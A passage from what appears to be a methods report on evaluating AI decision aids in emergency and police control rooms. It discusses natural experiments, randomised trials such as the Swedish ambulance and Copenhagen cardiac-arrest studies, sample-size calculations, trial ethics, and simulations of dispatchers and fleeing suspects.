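Suppliers also update their software after a trial. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use trial data on an old version to calculate limits on how well users would do with a new one. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse result than a wrong one, and that users trust a more accurate model more, which helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong. Trial data can contradict these assumptions but cannot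 prove them. The method works best when the correct answer is available for every case, as with cardiac arrests that a hospital later confirms or rules out. So far, the researchers have demonstrated it in a simulation.

To use these methods, a control room needs to store the advice, the software version, the information the software had at the time, the dispatcher's identity and decision, the times of the advice and the decision, and the result. It should also record whether the advice was on the screen and, if possible, whether the dispatcher looked at it. In a trial of a risk score for child-protection teams, *Better Together?* (2025) used the teams' discussion notes to check whether workers had looked at the score, and found that they had written it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. In the other cases, workers may have read the score without noting it.

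### Thresholds and queues

Some logs contain a natural experiment, in which an administrative rule or an accident separates similar cases much as a lottery would. For example, if the software alerts the dispatcher when a call scores 70 or more, calls that score 69 and 71 should be nearly alike except for the alert. Recognition of cardiac arrests probably rises with the score even without alerts, so the evaluator uses a regression discontinuity design, which fits a trend on each side of 70 and measures the jump between them at that score.

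Suppose the jump is 4 points, but a fault hides one in five alerts above the threshold. Only 80% of the calls above it then show an alert, so the effect of an alert that appears is 4 / 0.8 = 5 points. Statisticians call this version fuzzy. In either version, the room must keep the scores that fall below the threshold, and nothing else may change at 70, such as an automatic upgrade in priority. The result applies only to calls that score near 70. The method doesn't work for an interception aid that recommends positions in every chase, because that aid has no threshold.

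A telephone queue can also assign calls effectively at random. If half the call-takers have an aid and each call goes to whoever is free next, the evaluator can compare calls handled with and without the aid. The best control-room example of this approach is about conversation rather than software.

### How Manchester's call-takers and dispatchers coordinated

Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2020), in *Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations*, studied whether police dispatchers work faster when they can talk in person to the call-taker who wrote up the incident. They used data on nearly a million incidents that the public reported by phone to the Greater Manchester Police between November 2009 and December 2011. Nobody had recorded such conversations, so the researchers inferred them from time stamps.

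The force's staff worked in four buildings. Each dispatcher covered a fixed area near her building, while call-takers in all four took calls from anywhere in Greater Manchester. The phone system connected the first caller in the queue to the next free call-taker. In about a quarter of incidents, the call-taker happened to sit in the same room as the dispatcher. The dispatcher could then walk over and ask about an unclear entry, or get the important details without reading a long one. But while they talked, the call-taker had to set her status to "not ready" and could not answer the next call.

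The chance of sharing a room depended on the area, since some rooms had more call-takers than others, and areas also differ in their incidents. The researchers therefore compared incidents from the same hour while adjusting for both rooms:

$$\log y_i = \beta\,\text{SameRoom}_i + \text{hour} + \text{call-taker's room} + \text{dispatcher's room} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here y is a duration, such as the time until an officer arrives, and β is roughly the proportional change in y when the two share a room. The controls include the individual staff members and the incident's urgency grade.

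Sharing a room with the dispatcher cut both the time to assign an officer and the time until the officer arrived by about 2%, or about 24 seconds of the median 20-minute response time. Call-takers' "not ready" time rose by 2.5%. These are averages over all incidents, and the call-taker and dispatcher probably didn't speak in most of them, because call-takers spent time as "not ready" after only 30% of calls.

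The researchers checked whether the queue worked like a lottery. Features of the incident, the staff and their workload did not predict who shared a room (joint p = 0.15). A reorganisation in January 2012 allowed another check, because it moved every call-taker to one building and the dispatchers to two others. After the move, pairs who had once shared a room were no faster than other pairs, so familiarity or a common local dialect cannot easily explain the earlier difference. For incidents that call-takers had classed as violent crimes, the researchers estimate that the separation lengthened response times by 8%, about a minute at the median.

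Other evidence suggests that conversation was the cause. The same pair worked faster on days when their desks were closer together. The benefit was larger when the dispatcher was busy, and smaller in the month of the call-taker's performance review, when she had most reason to keep her "not ready" time down. Call-takers spent no longer on entries for colleagues who could see them, and the first lines of those entries were no longer than usual, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that they wrote better entries for those colleagues. This check is incomplete because the researchers could not read the confidential text itself. They also found no sign that faster work on one incident slowed the dispatcher's others, though they describe that test as weak.

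Greater speed did not seem to worsen results. Crimes in progress ended 11% sooner after the call when the two shared a room, and there was weaker evidence that fewer incidents turned into crimes. But as Battiston and colleagues acknowledge, the time stamps cannot show whether the dispatcher chose the right officer. They also cannot show what the two said to each other.

The same design could test an aid for call-takers in a room with a similar queue. It would not have worked for a dispatcher's aid in Manchester, because each area had one dispatcher who handled all its incidents, so comparing dispatchers would have meant comparing areas. The design also requires many incidents. A police control room with 1,000 chases a year could not realistically detect a 2% change in response time.

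### Recent work on Dutch dispatch data

In *Evidence-based Policing*, the Netherlands Institute for the Study of Crime and Law Enforcement (NSCR) now lists large-scale analyses of control-room data among the methods of its police research programme. The published work concerns workload and patrol rather than decision aids. *Operationalizing deployment time in police calls for service* (Langton, Verlaan and Ruiter, 2023) used Amsterdam dispatch data to examine how much time the police spend on different kinds of incident. The choice of time measure hardly affected the overall breakdown, but it did affect the results for shootings and health incidents, probably because the police send many units to them. If five cars each spend 20 minutes at a shooting, the incident takes 20 minutes by one measure and 100 by another. An evaluator would therefore have to choose the measure in advance, especially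 for the most urgent incidents.

Verlaan, Birks and van der Mei (2025), in *The Effect of Police Deployment Strategy on Emergency Response Times*, ran past calls through a simulation to study where patrol cars should wait between incidents. Their study also doesn't examine the dispatcher's choices during an incident. To study those choices with Dutch data, a control room would have to add to each incident's record the advice, when it appeared and where the dispatcher sent the cars.

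## Randomised trials in working dispatch centres

Silent running records what dispatchers decide when they cannot see the advice, but a comparison with a later live period has to allow for everything else that changed in between. A randomised trial avoids this problem by running the silent and live conditions over the same period. Each time an eligible incident occurs, a computer randomly shows or hides the advice, and the evaluator compares the results for the two groups of incidents.

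Of the two such trials mentioned earlier, only the Swedish one found that dispatchers made better choices with the software.

### How a lottery replaces the replay

Let Z be 1 when the computer shows the advice and 0 when it hides it. With Z = 1 the incident ends in Y(D(1)), and with Z = 0 it ends in Y(D(0)). Because chance alone sets Z, the two groups are alike on average in urgency, in traffic, and even in the facts that dispatchers know but never write down. The hidden group therefore shows how the other incidents would have gone without the advice:

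$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(D(1)) - Y(D(0))\,\right]$$

The right-hand side is the effect of the aid, as defined for the jeweller's robbery. To estimate it, the evaluator needs to know only which group each incident was in and how it turned out, not what the dispatcher said to the crew or what she would have chosen otherwise. The estimate is an average, so a trial with 1,000 robberies cannot show whether the bridge was the right place for the car in any one of them.

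Random assignment does not protect against differences in record-keeping that arise afterwards. If the software logs every chase automatically when it shows its advice, but staff log urgent chases less fully when it does not, an aid that has no effect can look harmful. To avoid this, the evaluator can get the outcome from someone outside the control room who does not know which group the incident was in, such as an ambulance crew member taking a pulse or a custody sergeant booking in a suspect.

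### Two patients and one ambulance

Spangler and colleagues ran the MADLAD trial from February 2021 to December 2024 in the Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland, which have about half a million people and at most 32 ambulances on the road. In each control room, two or three nurses answer the calls and one dispatcher assigns the ambulances. The dispatcher usually keeps an ambulance back for life-threatening calls, so the patients who queue are those the nurses have given a lower priority.

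When an ambulance came free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher ticked their names on the screen and pressed a button. She was supposed to leave out cases where something other than medical need would settle the choice, such as distance, a patient lying outdoors in the cold, or a nurse already at the bedside. A server then calculated a risk score for each patient and randomly assigned the decision to one of two groups. In the control group, it stored the scores and displayed nothing. In the other group, it marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. In both groups, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided who would get the ambulance.

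The model used 2,367 pieces of information, mostly words from the nurses' notes and answers to their triage questions. It predicted from these whether the crew would find something wrong on first examination, whether they would drive to hospital with lights and sirens, whether they would treat the patient on the way, and whether the patient would enter hospital within three days or die within thirty.

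The researchers judged the choice by a different measure, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, temperature and consciousness into a number from 0 to 21. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one tied for highest. Ambulance crews took most of the readings on arrival, without knowing the trial group, and hospital readings from the first 24 hours filled many of the gaps. Because the model had not been trained to predict NEWS, this measure gave the software less of an advantage over dispatchers, who may have had their own idea of need.

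This outcome did not depend on replaying calls, although the Swedish service does listen back to real calls in staff training, according to Region Västmanland's slides about its control room, *Sjukvårdens Larmcentral* (2025). The outcome also largely avoids the selective labels problem, because someone usually took both patients' vital signs, whichever of them got the first ambulance. The researchers could therefore see whether the rejected choice would have been better.

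| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations analysed | 585 | 660 |
| Ambulance went to the patient the model ranked highest | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |

Across all 1,245 situations, a random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers alone beat chance by 6.8 percentage points and dispatchers with the aid by 12.6, so the aid group made about one more correct choice for every 17 situations. The odds ratio for a correct choice with the aid, compared with no aid, was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047).

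A second measure, built from the same four results that the model predicts, also favoured the aid, with 69.6% correct against 63.0% without it at the one centre where the researchers could collect the hospital data. The average gap in NEWS between the patient who went first and those who waited also grew, from 0.62 to 1.08 with the aid, but this could plausibly be chance (p = 0.086). These measures show that the aid improved the order in which low-priority patients got an ambulance, but not that anyone recovered better. They measure process, though with an unusually good standard for judging whether the order was correct.

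### How firm the Swedish result is

The interval runs from no effect to a gain of about 11 points, and several features of the trial make it hard to rely on the p-value.

Spangler and colleagues had registered a target of 1,500 situations across both groups but stopped at 1,245 because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is much less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but it further reduced an already small sample. Even the planned sample seems to have been too small. Pilot data suggested that dispatchers would choose correctly in 65.3% of situations and the model in 70.3%. Under the usual formula, given below, detecting that difference requires about 1,367 situations in each group. With the sample they collected, the chance of detecting it was slightly under half.

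Dispatchers also seem to have tried to get around the randomisation. The researchers expected some of them to press the button again when no advice appeared, so they wrote code that kept the same set of patients in the same group. A dispatcher could still trigger a new randomisation by adding a patient. Before any exclusions, 969 situations had the scores shown and 876 had them hidden. Randomising with equal odds would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time. The researchers discarded 350 randomisations, nearly all because no ambulance had gone out before the next comparison of the same patients, and 200 of the 350 were in the control group. If dispatchers triggered new randomisations mainly when they felt unsure, the aided group would contain harder choices. Age, sex and average NEWS were similar in the two groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

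The trial lost another 250 situations because patients withdrew. The ethics authority had allowed the researchers to inform patients by post afterwards, and one patient's refusal removed the whole situation. The published counts imply that refusals removed 159 of 819 situations (19%) from the aided group and 91 of 676 (13%) from the control group. Patients did not know their group, so the rates should have been closer, and one of the counts may be wrong. Spangler and colleagues report that the patients who withdrew resembled those who remained.

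Even with the hospital readings, 3.7% to 4.8% of the vital-sign values for each component of the score were missing. The researchers filled these in by multiple imputation, in which software predicts each missing value several times with some randomness and then pools the results. They acknowledge that changing the random seed, the number that starts the random process, can move the main result to either side of the 5% significance threshold.

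Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, though only one reviewer made the ratings. The aid probably improved the choices a little, but how much is still uncertain. A second trial with three or four thousand situations would be far more useful than another analysis of this one.

### Twenty-two points per changed decision

The trial also gives an estimate of something that an ordinary log cannot, namely how much better the decisions became in the cases where the advice changed them. Showing the scores raised the following rate from 54.0% to 80.9%, so it apparently changed 26.9% of the choices. The share of correct choices rose by 5.8 points. If all of that gain came from the changed choices, then

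$$\text{gain per changed decision} = \frac{68.3-62.5}{80.9-54.0} = \frac{5.8}{26.9} \approx 0.22$$

or about 22 percentage points. Spangler and colleagues do not report this figure. It comes from dividing two of their published differences, and it needs assumptions that they did not have to make.

The division gives the average gain only if the mark on the screen never drove a dispatcher away from the recommended patient. If it sometimes did, the aid changed more than 26.9% of choices. The aid must also have affected the outcome only through the choice of patient. It did speed up dispatch, but sending an ambulance a minute or two sooner does not change which patient is sicker, and it can have altered few of the readings when patients were waiting half an hour anyway. This assumption would be much harder to defend for an outcome like survival, because a faster ambulance might help whoever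 gets it. In situations with three or more patients, the mark might also have changed the choice between two patients who were not recommended, but the average situation had only 2.2 patients.

The figure is also imprecise. Dividing the ends of the trial's interval by 26.9% gives a range from zero to about 40 points.

Spangler and colleagues knew the vital signs of both patients, so they could also check how often the marked patient in the aided group was the sickest, even when the dispatcher chose someone else. This was the case 72.2% of the time, which is the rate the room would have achieved by following every recommendation. The 22-point estimate gives almost the same result, since dispatchers rejected the advice in 19.1% of situations and 68.3 + 19.1 × 0.216 comes to 72.4%.

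Following the advice that dispatchers rejected would have gained about 3.9 points overall. They rejected it in 19.1% of situations, so the gain would have been about 20 points per rejection, nearly as much as from the advice they accepted. If they had been good at spotting the model's mistakes, following the rejected advice would have gained little or done harm. Judged by vital signs, their discretion therefore made the choices worse. But the researchers did this analysis after the fact, and vital signs don't capture everything that matters. A nurse may be right to argue for a patient who is in severe pain or lives alone.

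The colours made little difference to how often dispatchers followed the advice. They followed red marks 81.7% of the time and orange marks 80.3%, although the marked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones. Dispatchers may also have come to trust the tool less. The odds of following it fell by an estimated 2% a month (p = 0.07), which Spangler and colleagues treat as no evidence of change. But a fall of that size would cut the odds by more than half over the nearly four years of the trial.

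### Copenhagen's alerts and what the recordings were for

In Copenhagen, the alerts did not significantly improve recognition of cardiac arrests. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible because dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests.

Recognition was 2.6 points higher with the alerts, with a rough 95% interval of −2 to 7 points, so the trial does not rule out a benefit. It would have needed about 1,740 confirmed arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.6 points. The researchers collected 654 in total over sixteen months, and at that pace the trial would have taken about seven years.

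The Swedish aid had much more opportunity to help. Dispatchers there disagreed with the hidden advice in 46% of situations, and they requested the comparison themselves by pressing a button when they had to choose. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a phone call, and most alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues call for more training and a more specific model. A more specific model seems more promising, since training people to obey an alert that is usually wrong has obvious drawbacks.

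The researchers randomised 5,242 calls but excluded the 4,283 false alerts from the comparison. They calculated how many more ambulances would go out if dispatchers acted on every false alert, but because the calls were randomised, they could have measured how many more actually went out. An evaluator who repeats the design should keep those calls and compare the rate of needless emergency responses in the two groups.

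The measures in this trial came from different places, and only some of them needed a replay:

| What the researchers wanted to know | Where the answer came from | Stored recording needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the patient have a cardiac arrest? | Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry | No |
| When did the model flag the call? | Time stored by the software | No, but the model needed live audio |
| When did the dispatcher recognise the arrest? | Reviewers who listened to the call | Yes |
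| When did instructions for chest compressions begin? | Reviewers who listened to the call | Yes |

The reviewers did not know which group a call belonged to. The main measure was whether the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest, and a room without recordings could use the type of response the dispatcher sent to measure this. It could not recover the two timings so easily, so it would have missed the finding that the alerts did not speed up recognition. Blomberg and colleagues found that dispatchers began instructions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it, a difference that could again be due to chance.

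### A lottery for police incidents

Police control rooms have also run randomised trials, though the ones below tested ways of responding to callers rather than advice to dispatchers. *FAST Policing by Telephone*, by Rothwell, McFadzien and colleagues (2022), compared sending a car with putting the caller straight through to an officer on the phone, for 1,016 calls in Kent. *Enhanced video response (EVR)*, by Gates (2025), compared a video meeting with ordinary handling for 1,059 non-emergency calls in Dorset. Arrests followed in 10.6% of the video cases and 6.3% of the others.

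The Dorset trial shows two design problems to avoid. First, a control-room supervisor decided which calls were eligible, and calls were then assigned to groups by the last digit of their reference number. Anyone who knows this rule and can see the number can predict the group and exclude a case to keep it out of that group. Nothing suggests that the supervisor did this, and *Responding to nonemergency calls for service via video* (Gates, Ariel and Assaraf, 2025), the journal version, describes the assignment as random. Still, having a server assign the group at random after someone has entered the case would prevent it. Second, the video calls had their own team of ten officers and two sergeants, while the other calls joined the usual backlog. The assignment made the two groups of callers similar, but the trial could not separate the effect of video from the effect of twelve extra staff.

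The simplest design for an interception aid would randomise each chase. In the jeweller's robbery, the call-taker enters the crime, the software computes its positions, and the server randomly shows them to the dispatcher or withholds them. The incident stays in the same group if someone closes and reopens it. The evaluator takes the outcome from custody records, using a definition she fixed beforehand, such as an arrest within two hours. She counts every chase in its assigned group, even if the dispatcher ignored the advice, because dispatchers do not ignore advice at random.

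An evaluator would learn less from a police trial than from the Swedish ambulance trial. The ambulance crews' readings identified the sicker patient whichever one the dispatcher chose, but nobody measures whether a police car at the junction would have stopped a van that went over the bridge. The evaluator would learn the average effect of showing the advice, but could not check how well the software would do if dispatchers always followed it.

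Randomising single incidents also fails if what happens in one incident affects another. This is called spillover, and in a control room it can happen through the dispatcher's memory or through the cars.

Dispatchers who have learned the software's usual advice may follow it even when it is hidden, which makes the aid look less useful than it is. Blomberg and colleagues mention this learning as a possible weakness of their trial. Spangler and colleagues looked for it and found that the control group's choices did not improve over the four years. That is only mildly reassuring for the police, because advice about fixed places such as bridges is probably easier to learn than advice about patients, who rarely come back with the same symptoms.

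Sharing cars between chases causes an error in the other direction. If two chases overlap and the software leads the dispatcher to send five cars to one, fewer are left for the other. If the other chase is in the control group, the aid worsens the control group's results and so looks better than it is.

### Randomising by shift, dispatcher or room

To deal with the competition for cars, the server can randomise whole shifts, so that either every chase on a shift has the advice or none does. The evaluator can then also compare response times for all the other calls. She should balance the two kinds of shift between day and night and between weekdays and weekends, and leave out chases that run across a change of shift. Staff will know whether their shift has the advice, and some may try to swap. Learning remains a problem because the same dispatcher works both kinds of shift and can carry what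 she learns from the advice into shifts without it.

Learning is less of a problem if each dispatcher stays in one group throughout. Gude, Valentin and colleagues (2025) did this when they tested live video from callers' phones in a Danish ambulance control room (*Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls*). They divided 20 dispatchers into two groups, mostly by pairing people with similar records and drawing lots within each pair. The phone system sent each call to whoever had been idle longest. Dispatchers with video gave 33.3% of calls the highest urgency, compared with 38.4% for those without.

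The trial covered 18,745 calls, and yet its 95% interval for that 5-point difference ran from about 0 to 10. Had all the calls been independent, it would have been about 1.4 points on either side. The reason is that calls handled by the same dispatcher share her habits, so the hundredth call adds less information than the first. Statisticians express the loss as a factor by which the sample has to grow:

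$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of incidents per dispatcher, shift or room, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between them. The Danish intervals imply a factor of about 13. With about 940 calls per dispatcher, a ρ of about 0.013 is enough to produce that factor.

Gude and colleagues raise another difficulty. Dispatchers with video took half a minute longer to send help, so they may have answered fewer calls in busy periods, and the calls handled with and without video may therefore differ. An aid that slows its users could cause the same problem in any room that routes work to whoever is free.

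When the software changes how a whole room works, the trial has to randomise whole rooms. Few managers will accept that half of their rooms never get it. In a stepped-wedge trial, every room starts without the aid and ends with it, as in the staggered roll-out described earlier, but the order in which they switch is random instead of chosen by managers. *Health Services and Economic Impacts of the Limit of Detection* describes a trial of this kind in four Australian hospitals. A statistician drew the switching dates at random before the trial started, and each hospital went from usual care through four weeks of training to the new procedure.

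With so few sites, chance can strongly affect the result. Four rooms that start using the aid on four different dates can do so in only 24 orders. Even if the aid has no effect, there is a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of drawing the order that makes it look best. With three rooms, the chance is 1 in 6. Regression models can give smaller p-values from the same data, but only by making assumptions about how rooms vary over time.

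Ambulance services have used the stepped design in control rooms. Region Västmanland's slides describe one in which nurses at three centres began receiving monthly feedback on 14 measures. Their documentation improved somewhat, and they may have become slightly more cautious in setting priorities. *Identification of Anterior Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke During the Emergency Call* is the protocol for another, in six German districts with one control centre each. Its researchers did not randomise the order. They also changed procedures for the control centre, the ambulance crews, the emergency doctors and the stroke units at the same time, so even a random order would not have shown how much of any benefit began in the control centre.

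### How many chases a trial needs

For two equal groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of incidents needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator needs about 354 chases in each group to detect a rise in arrests from 30% to 40%. She needs about 1,374 in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample.

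Planning for the smaller rise is safer. If the aid changed 27% of decisions, as in Sweden, each change would have to raise the chance of an arrest by 37 percentage points to produce a 10-point gain overall. A 5-point gain would take about 19 points per change. The Swedish figures are only a rough guide because they come from choices between patients rather than junctions, but they are the only ones available from a live trial.

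Clustering raises these numbers, by an amount that depends heavily on the unit. The correlations below are assumptions:

| The lottery chooses | Chases per unit | ρ | Chases per group, 30% to 40% | Chases per group, 30% to 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chases | 1 | none | 354 | 1,374 |
| Twelve-hour shifts | 1.4 | 0.05 | about 360 | about 1,400 |
| Rooms | 500 | 0.01 | about 2,120 | about 8,230 |

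A room with 1,000 chases a year has about 1.4 per shift, so randomising by shift barely increases the sample needed, though the increase is a little larger if chases cluster on busy nights. Randomising by shift therefore suits trials of interception aids. It would be a poor choice for a tool that advises on a hundred calls a shift, because the same correlation within shifts would multiply the required sample by six. Randomising whole rooms would take five rooms in each group to detect the larger rise and 17 to detect the smaller one.

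A single room with 1,000 chases a year could finish the smaller of the first two trials in under nine months and the larger in about two years and nine months. A room with 100 chases a year would need seven years for the smaller one, so it would have to join with other rooms or measure a more common outcome, such as whether any crew saw the suspect.

No realistic trial can show whether an aid causes rare disasters. Suppose one chase in 1,000 ends with a serious injury and the software doubles that to one in 500. Detecting the change would take about 23,500 chases in each group. If there were no injuries in a trial with 1,374 aided chases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 460. Evaluators therefore have to examine each case of rare harm as it happens, which puts a control room that cannot replay its incidents at a disadvantage.

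### Hiding advice in a live emergency

An obvious objection to a trial is that it withholds advice that might save someone. In the Copenhagen trial, the software correctly detected a cardiac arrest in 336 calls without alerting the dispatcher. If the 2.6-point difference in recognition was real, dispatchers missed about nine of those arrests because they did not see an alert.

However, nobody knew beforehand that the alerts would help, and the control group received the same care that everyone had received the year before. Showing the advice to everybody is also an experiment on the public, but without a comparison group. Hiding the advice becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit accumulates, which is a reason to run the trial early.

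The stakes also matter. Spangler and colleagues admitted only patients whom a nurse had already judged low-priority, and a monitoring committee watched for harm and identified none. The Dorset police excluded almost four fifths of the non-emergency calls in the area, many because an officer needed to check on someone's welfare in person. The Dutch proposal would also start with low-stakes cases, in this instance unpaid fines. However, good results in mild cases may not carry over to urgent ones, where dispatchers have less time to read the screen.

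Consent is hard to obtain because researchers cannot ask a caller to read an information sheet during an emergency, or ask a fleeing suspect for consent at all. The Swedish trial wrote to patients afterwards, which respected their wishes but lost a sixth of the remaining situations. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers gave written consent, and the ethics committee waived the need for its own approval. A police trial would also affect victims and bystanders, so an outside body should approve the design and have the power to stop the trial.

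Delay can rule out a randomised trial, because few managers will agree to switch a tool off at random once every dispatcher relies on it. *Emergency Medical Services Streaming Enabled Evaluation In Trauma*, which reports a British feasibility trial of video from emergency callers, supports a larger study. But its summary notes that ambulance services are adopting livestreaming so quickly that the next study may need a different design.

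### What the College of Policing recommends

In *Impact evaluation* (2025), the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommends randomised trials of AI tools as the most robust way to measure impact. It says that, for the most part, these trials should work like any other. It also advises forces to test a tool again after deployment, in proportion to its risks. For higher-risk tools with little outside testing, it suggests an independent evaluator such as a local university, and it considers independent evaluation almost certainly necessary before any national roll-out.

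The guidance also suggests asking the supplier to pay for the independent evaluation. That may be the only way to fund one, but the force should then publish the evaluation plan in advance and make sure the supplier cannot withhold the results.

Alongside the trial, the College advises forces to interview staff and observe them at work to learn how they use the tool, particularly whether the person in charge of the decision exercises judgement or just accepts the output. The Swedish results show why that question also needs outcome data. Dispatchers there overrode the software about a fifth of the time, which an observer might have taken as a good sign of independence, but most of their overrides did not improve the choice.

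Where a trial is not feasible, the College suggests the difference-in-differences method, which compares two groups before and after the change. One of its examples is a tool introduced along with many other changes. That seems to me a reason to randomise, because an ordinary comparison room cannot separate the aid's effect from the effects of the other changes. Only a trial that randomly hides the aid's advice, and nothing else, within a room that has all the changes can still isolate the advice's effect.

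## Simulations and staged incidents

A control room that handles 100 chases a year would need seven years to run even a small randomised trial, but it can simulate or stage as many chases as it needs. In a computer simulation, software takes the dispatcher's place and makes decisions using rules the researcher has written. In a staged incident, a real dispatcher handles an invented call while the researcher records what she does. Of the two, only staged incidents provide evidence of how people decide, with or without an aid. A simulation shows what follows from its rules, which is useful if the rules are well founded and too complicated to work through by hand.

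### Paoletti's simulated dispatchers

Paoletti built her simulation while the Dutch interception aid was still under development. She interviewed three police officers and one dispatcher, and combined their accounts with published research on decisions under pressure and on how people adopt new technology. Each run has two simulated dispatchers, one on the phone and one on the radio, and one officer for each car. Simulated time advances in 30-second steps.

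Without the aid, how long the dispatchers take depends mainly on whether they know the area, have experience of such chases and know which way the suspect went. The radio dispatcher then takes 30 seconds to give the officers the plan, plus 30 to 60 more for each officer who disagrees. With the aid, the dispatchers also decide whether to wait for its advice and whether to adopt it. Paoletti tried running times of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, each with four displays: possible escape routes, routes with their probabilities, recommended positions, or all three.

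On average, the dispatchers took longer to decide with the aid. They needed 1.38 minutes without it, about 1.65 minutes with a 30-second version that showed positions, and about 2.5 minutes when the software ran for 120 seconds. These delays matter because a van at 80 km/h covers about 360 metres in the extra 16 seconds and 1.5 kilometres in the extra 67.

The simulated dispatchers adopted the advice in about 46% of runs with the best versions of the aid and in fewer than 30% with the slowest, which lacked positions. Dispatchers who were inexperienced or did not know the area used the aid most. When dispatchers passed the advice on, officers accepted it almost nine times out of ten.

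### Delays and probabilities that Paoletti assumed

Much of the extra decision time follows from the assumed delays. Paoletti assumed that dispatchers need 30 seconds to evaluate recommended positions, and 60 seconds if they see only routes and must work out positions themselves. A dispatcher who waits for the 120-second version and reads its positions therefore needs 150 seconds, which is the 2.5 minutes in the results. Versions whose running and reading times added up to the same total produced the same distribution of decision times. So the advantage of showing positions comes from the assumption that dispatchers evaluate them twice as fast as routes. Real dispatchers might understand a map of routes at a glance, or spend two minutes deciding whether to accept a recommended position.

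The adoption figures depend on assumed probabilities. If a dispatcher's own plan differs from the aid's, the chance that she adopts the advice is

$$P(\text{adopt}) = 0.55\,U + 0.45\,E + g - l$$

Here U is how useful she finds the aid and E how easy she finds it to use, both between 0 and 1. The gain g reflects how much of the software's reasoning she can see, and the loss l applies if she has trouble handling several pieces of information at once. A dispatcher who rates both usefulness and ease at 0.5 starts with a 50% chance of adopting the advice. The display then changes that chance by the following number of percentage points:

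| What the screen shows | Third of dispatchers best at handling information | Middle third | Weakest third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Routes | +10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Routes and probabilities | +20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Routes, probabilities and positions | +30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |

Paoletti found that simulated dispatchers adopted the advice about equally often whether the screen showed only positions or everything, and concluded that speed matters more than transparency. But she had spread the ability to handle information evenly across the dispatchers, so the gains and losses in the table cancel out, and transparency could hardly have made a difference on average.

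In another experiment, everyone trusted the aid completely. Dispatchers took almost two minutes to decide, but the time to brief the officers fell from 1.46 minutes to 0.66 because the officers always agreed and had nothing to discuss. The whole process took about 2.6 minutes, compared with 2.8 without the aid. This is a plausible benefit of trust, although bad advice would also send officers to the wrong bridge sooner. The result suggests that a study should time the briefing as well as the decision.

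Paoletti acknowledges that her numbers have a weak basis and says readers should interpret the results only qualitatively. An experienced dispatcher largely agreed that the results were plausible, but he had helped her set up the model. For evidence from actual users, she cites a 1988 experiment by Sharda and colleagues, in which a group with a decision aid spent longer on its decisions than a group without one. The experiment supports the direction of her result but not its size.

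The comparison is least realistic for inexperienced dispatchers. In practice, a dispatcher who cannot form a plan quickly often leaves the officers to organise themselves. Paoletti assumed that dispatchers always produce a plan, because otherwise she would have had no decision time to compare. The simulation therefore compares the aid with a slow decision that a real novice might never make.

Because the model leaves out the chase, it cannot show whether the police would catch more suspects. The aid was unfinished, so Paoletti represented it only by its running time and display. Its plan matched the dispatcher's at random, with a higher probability if the dispatcher had experience or knew the area. The decision times and adoption rate would have been the same whether the aid always chose the right bridge or always chose the wrong one.

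### Calculating and panicking suspects

A researcher also needs a model of the suspect to simulate captures. *The Effect of Models of Fugitive Behavior on Police Interception Strategies* (Van Droffelaar, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2025) compares two. The "cool" suspect has planned the escape and avoids cameras, treating each one as if it added 30 seconds to the journey. The "hot" suspect is under stress and ignores cameras, but dislikes traffic lights and tunnels more than the cool one does and prefers wide, fast roads. Both sometimes take a wrong turn. The researchers based the order and approximate size of these preferences on interviews with experts.

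They simulated 1,000 routes for each version of the two models in Utrecht, in the rural Dutch town of Winterswijk and in Manhattan. An optimiser chose police positions for each set of routes, and the researchers then tested those positions on the routes from the other models.

In Utrecht, many roads out of the centre are about equally attractive, and the hot and cool suspects chose different ones. Positions that suited one model did badly against another, although one junction in the east of the city worked for all models. Winterswijk has few roads to the German border, so most positions worked whichever suspect was driving. In Manhattan, both kinds of suspect mostly used the riverside roads, and positions chosen for one kind also worked well against the other, except when the hot suspect made many wrong turns. Pooling the routes from the hot and cool models gave positions that were generally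 reliable but not much better than the rest, so they are a reasonable choice for a control room that doesn't know what kind of suspect it is chasing.

An evaluator who scores an aid in a city like Utrecht could therefore change the result by changing the simulated suspect. Van Droffelaar and colleagues say that no empirical data on fugitives' routes exist, so nobody can yet check which model of the suspect is closer to the truth. Reporting the score under each model would show how much it depends on that choice, but would not reveal errors that the models share. For example, Zuurdeeg (2024) points out that interception research often assumes an empty city in which suspects and police all drive at the maximum speed.

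### A pursuit through the Rotterdam metro

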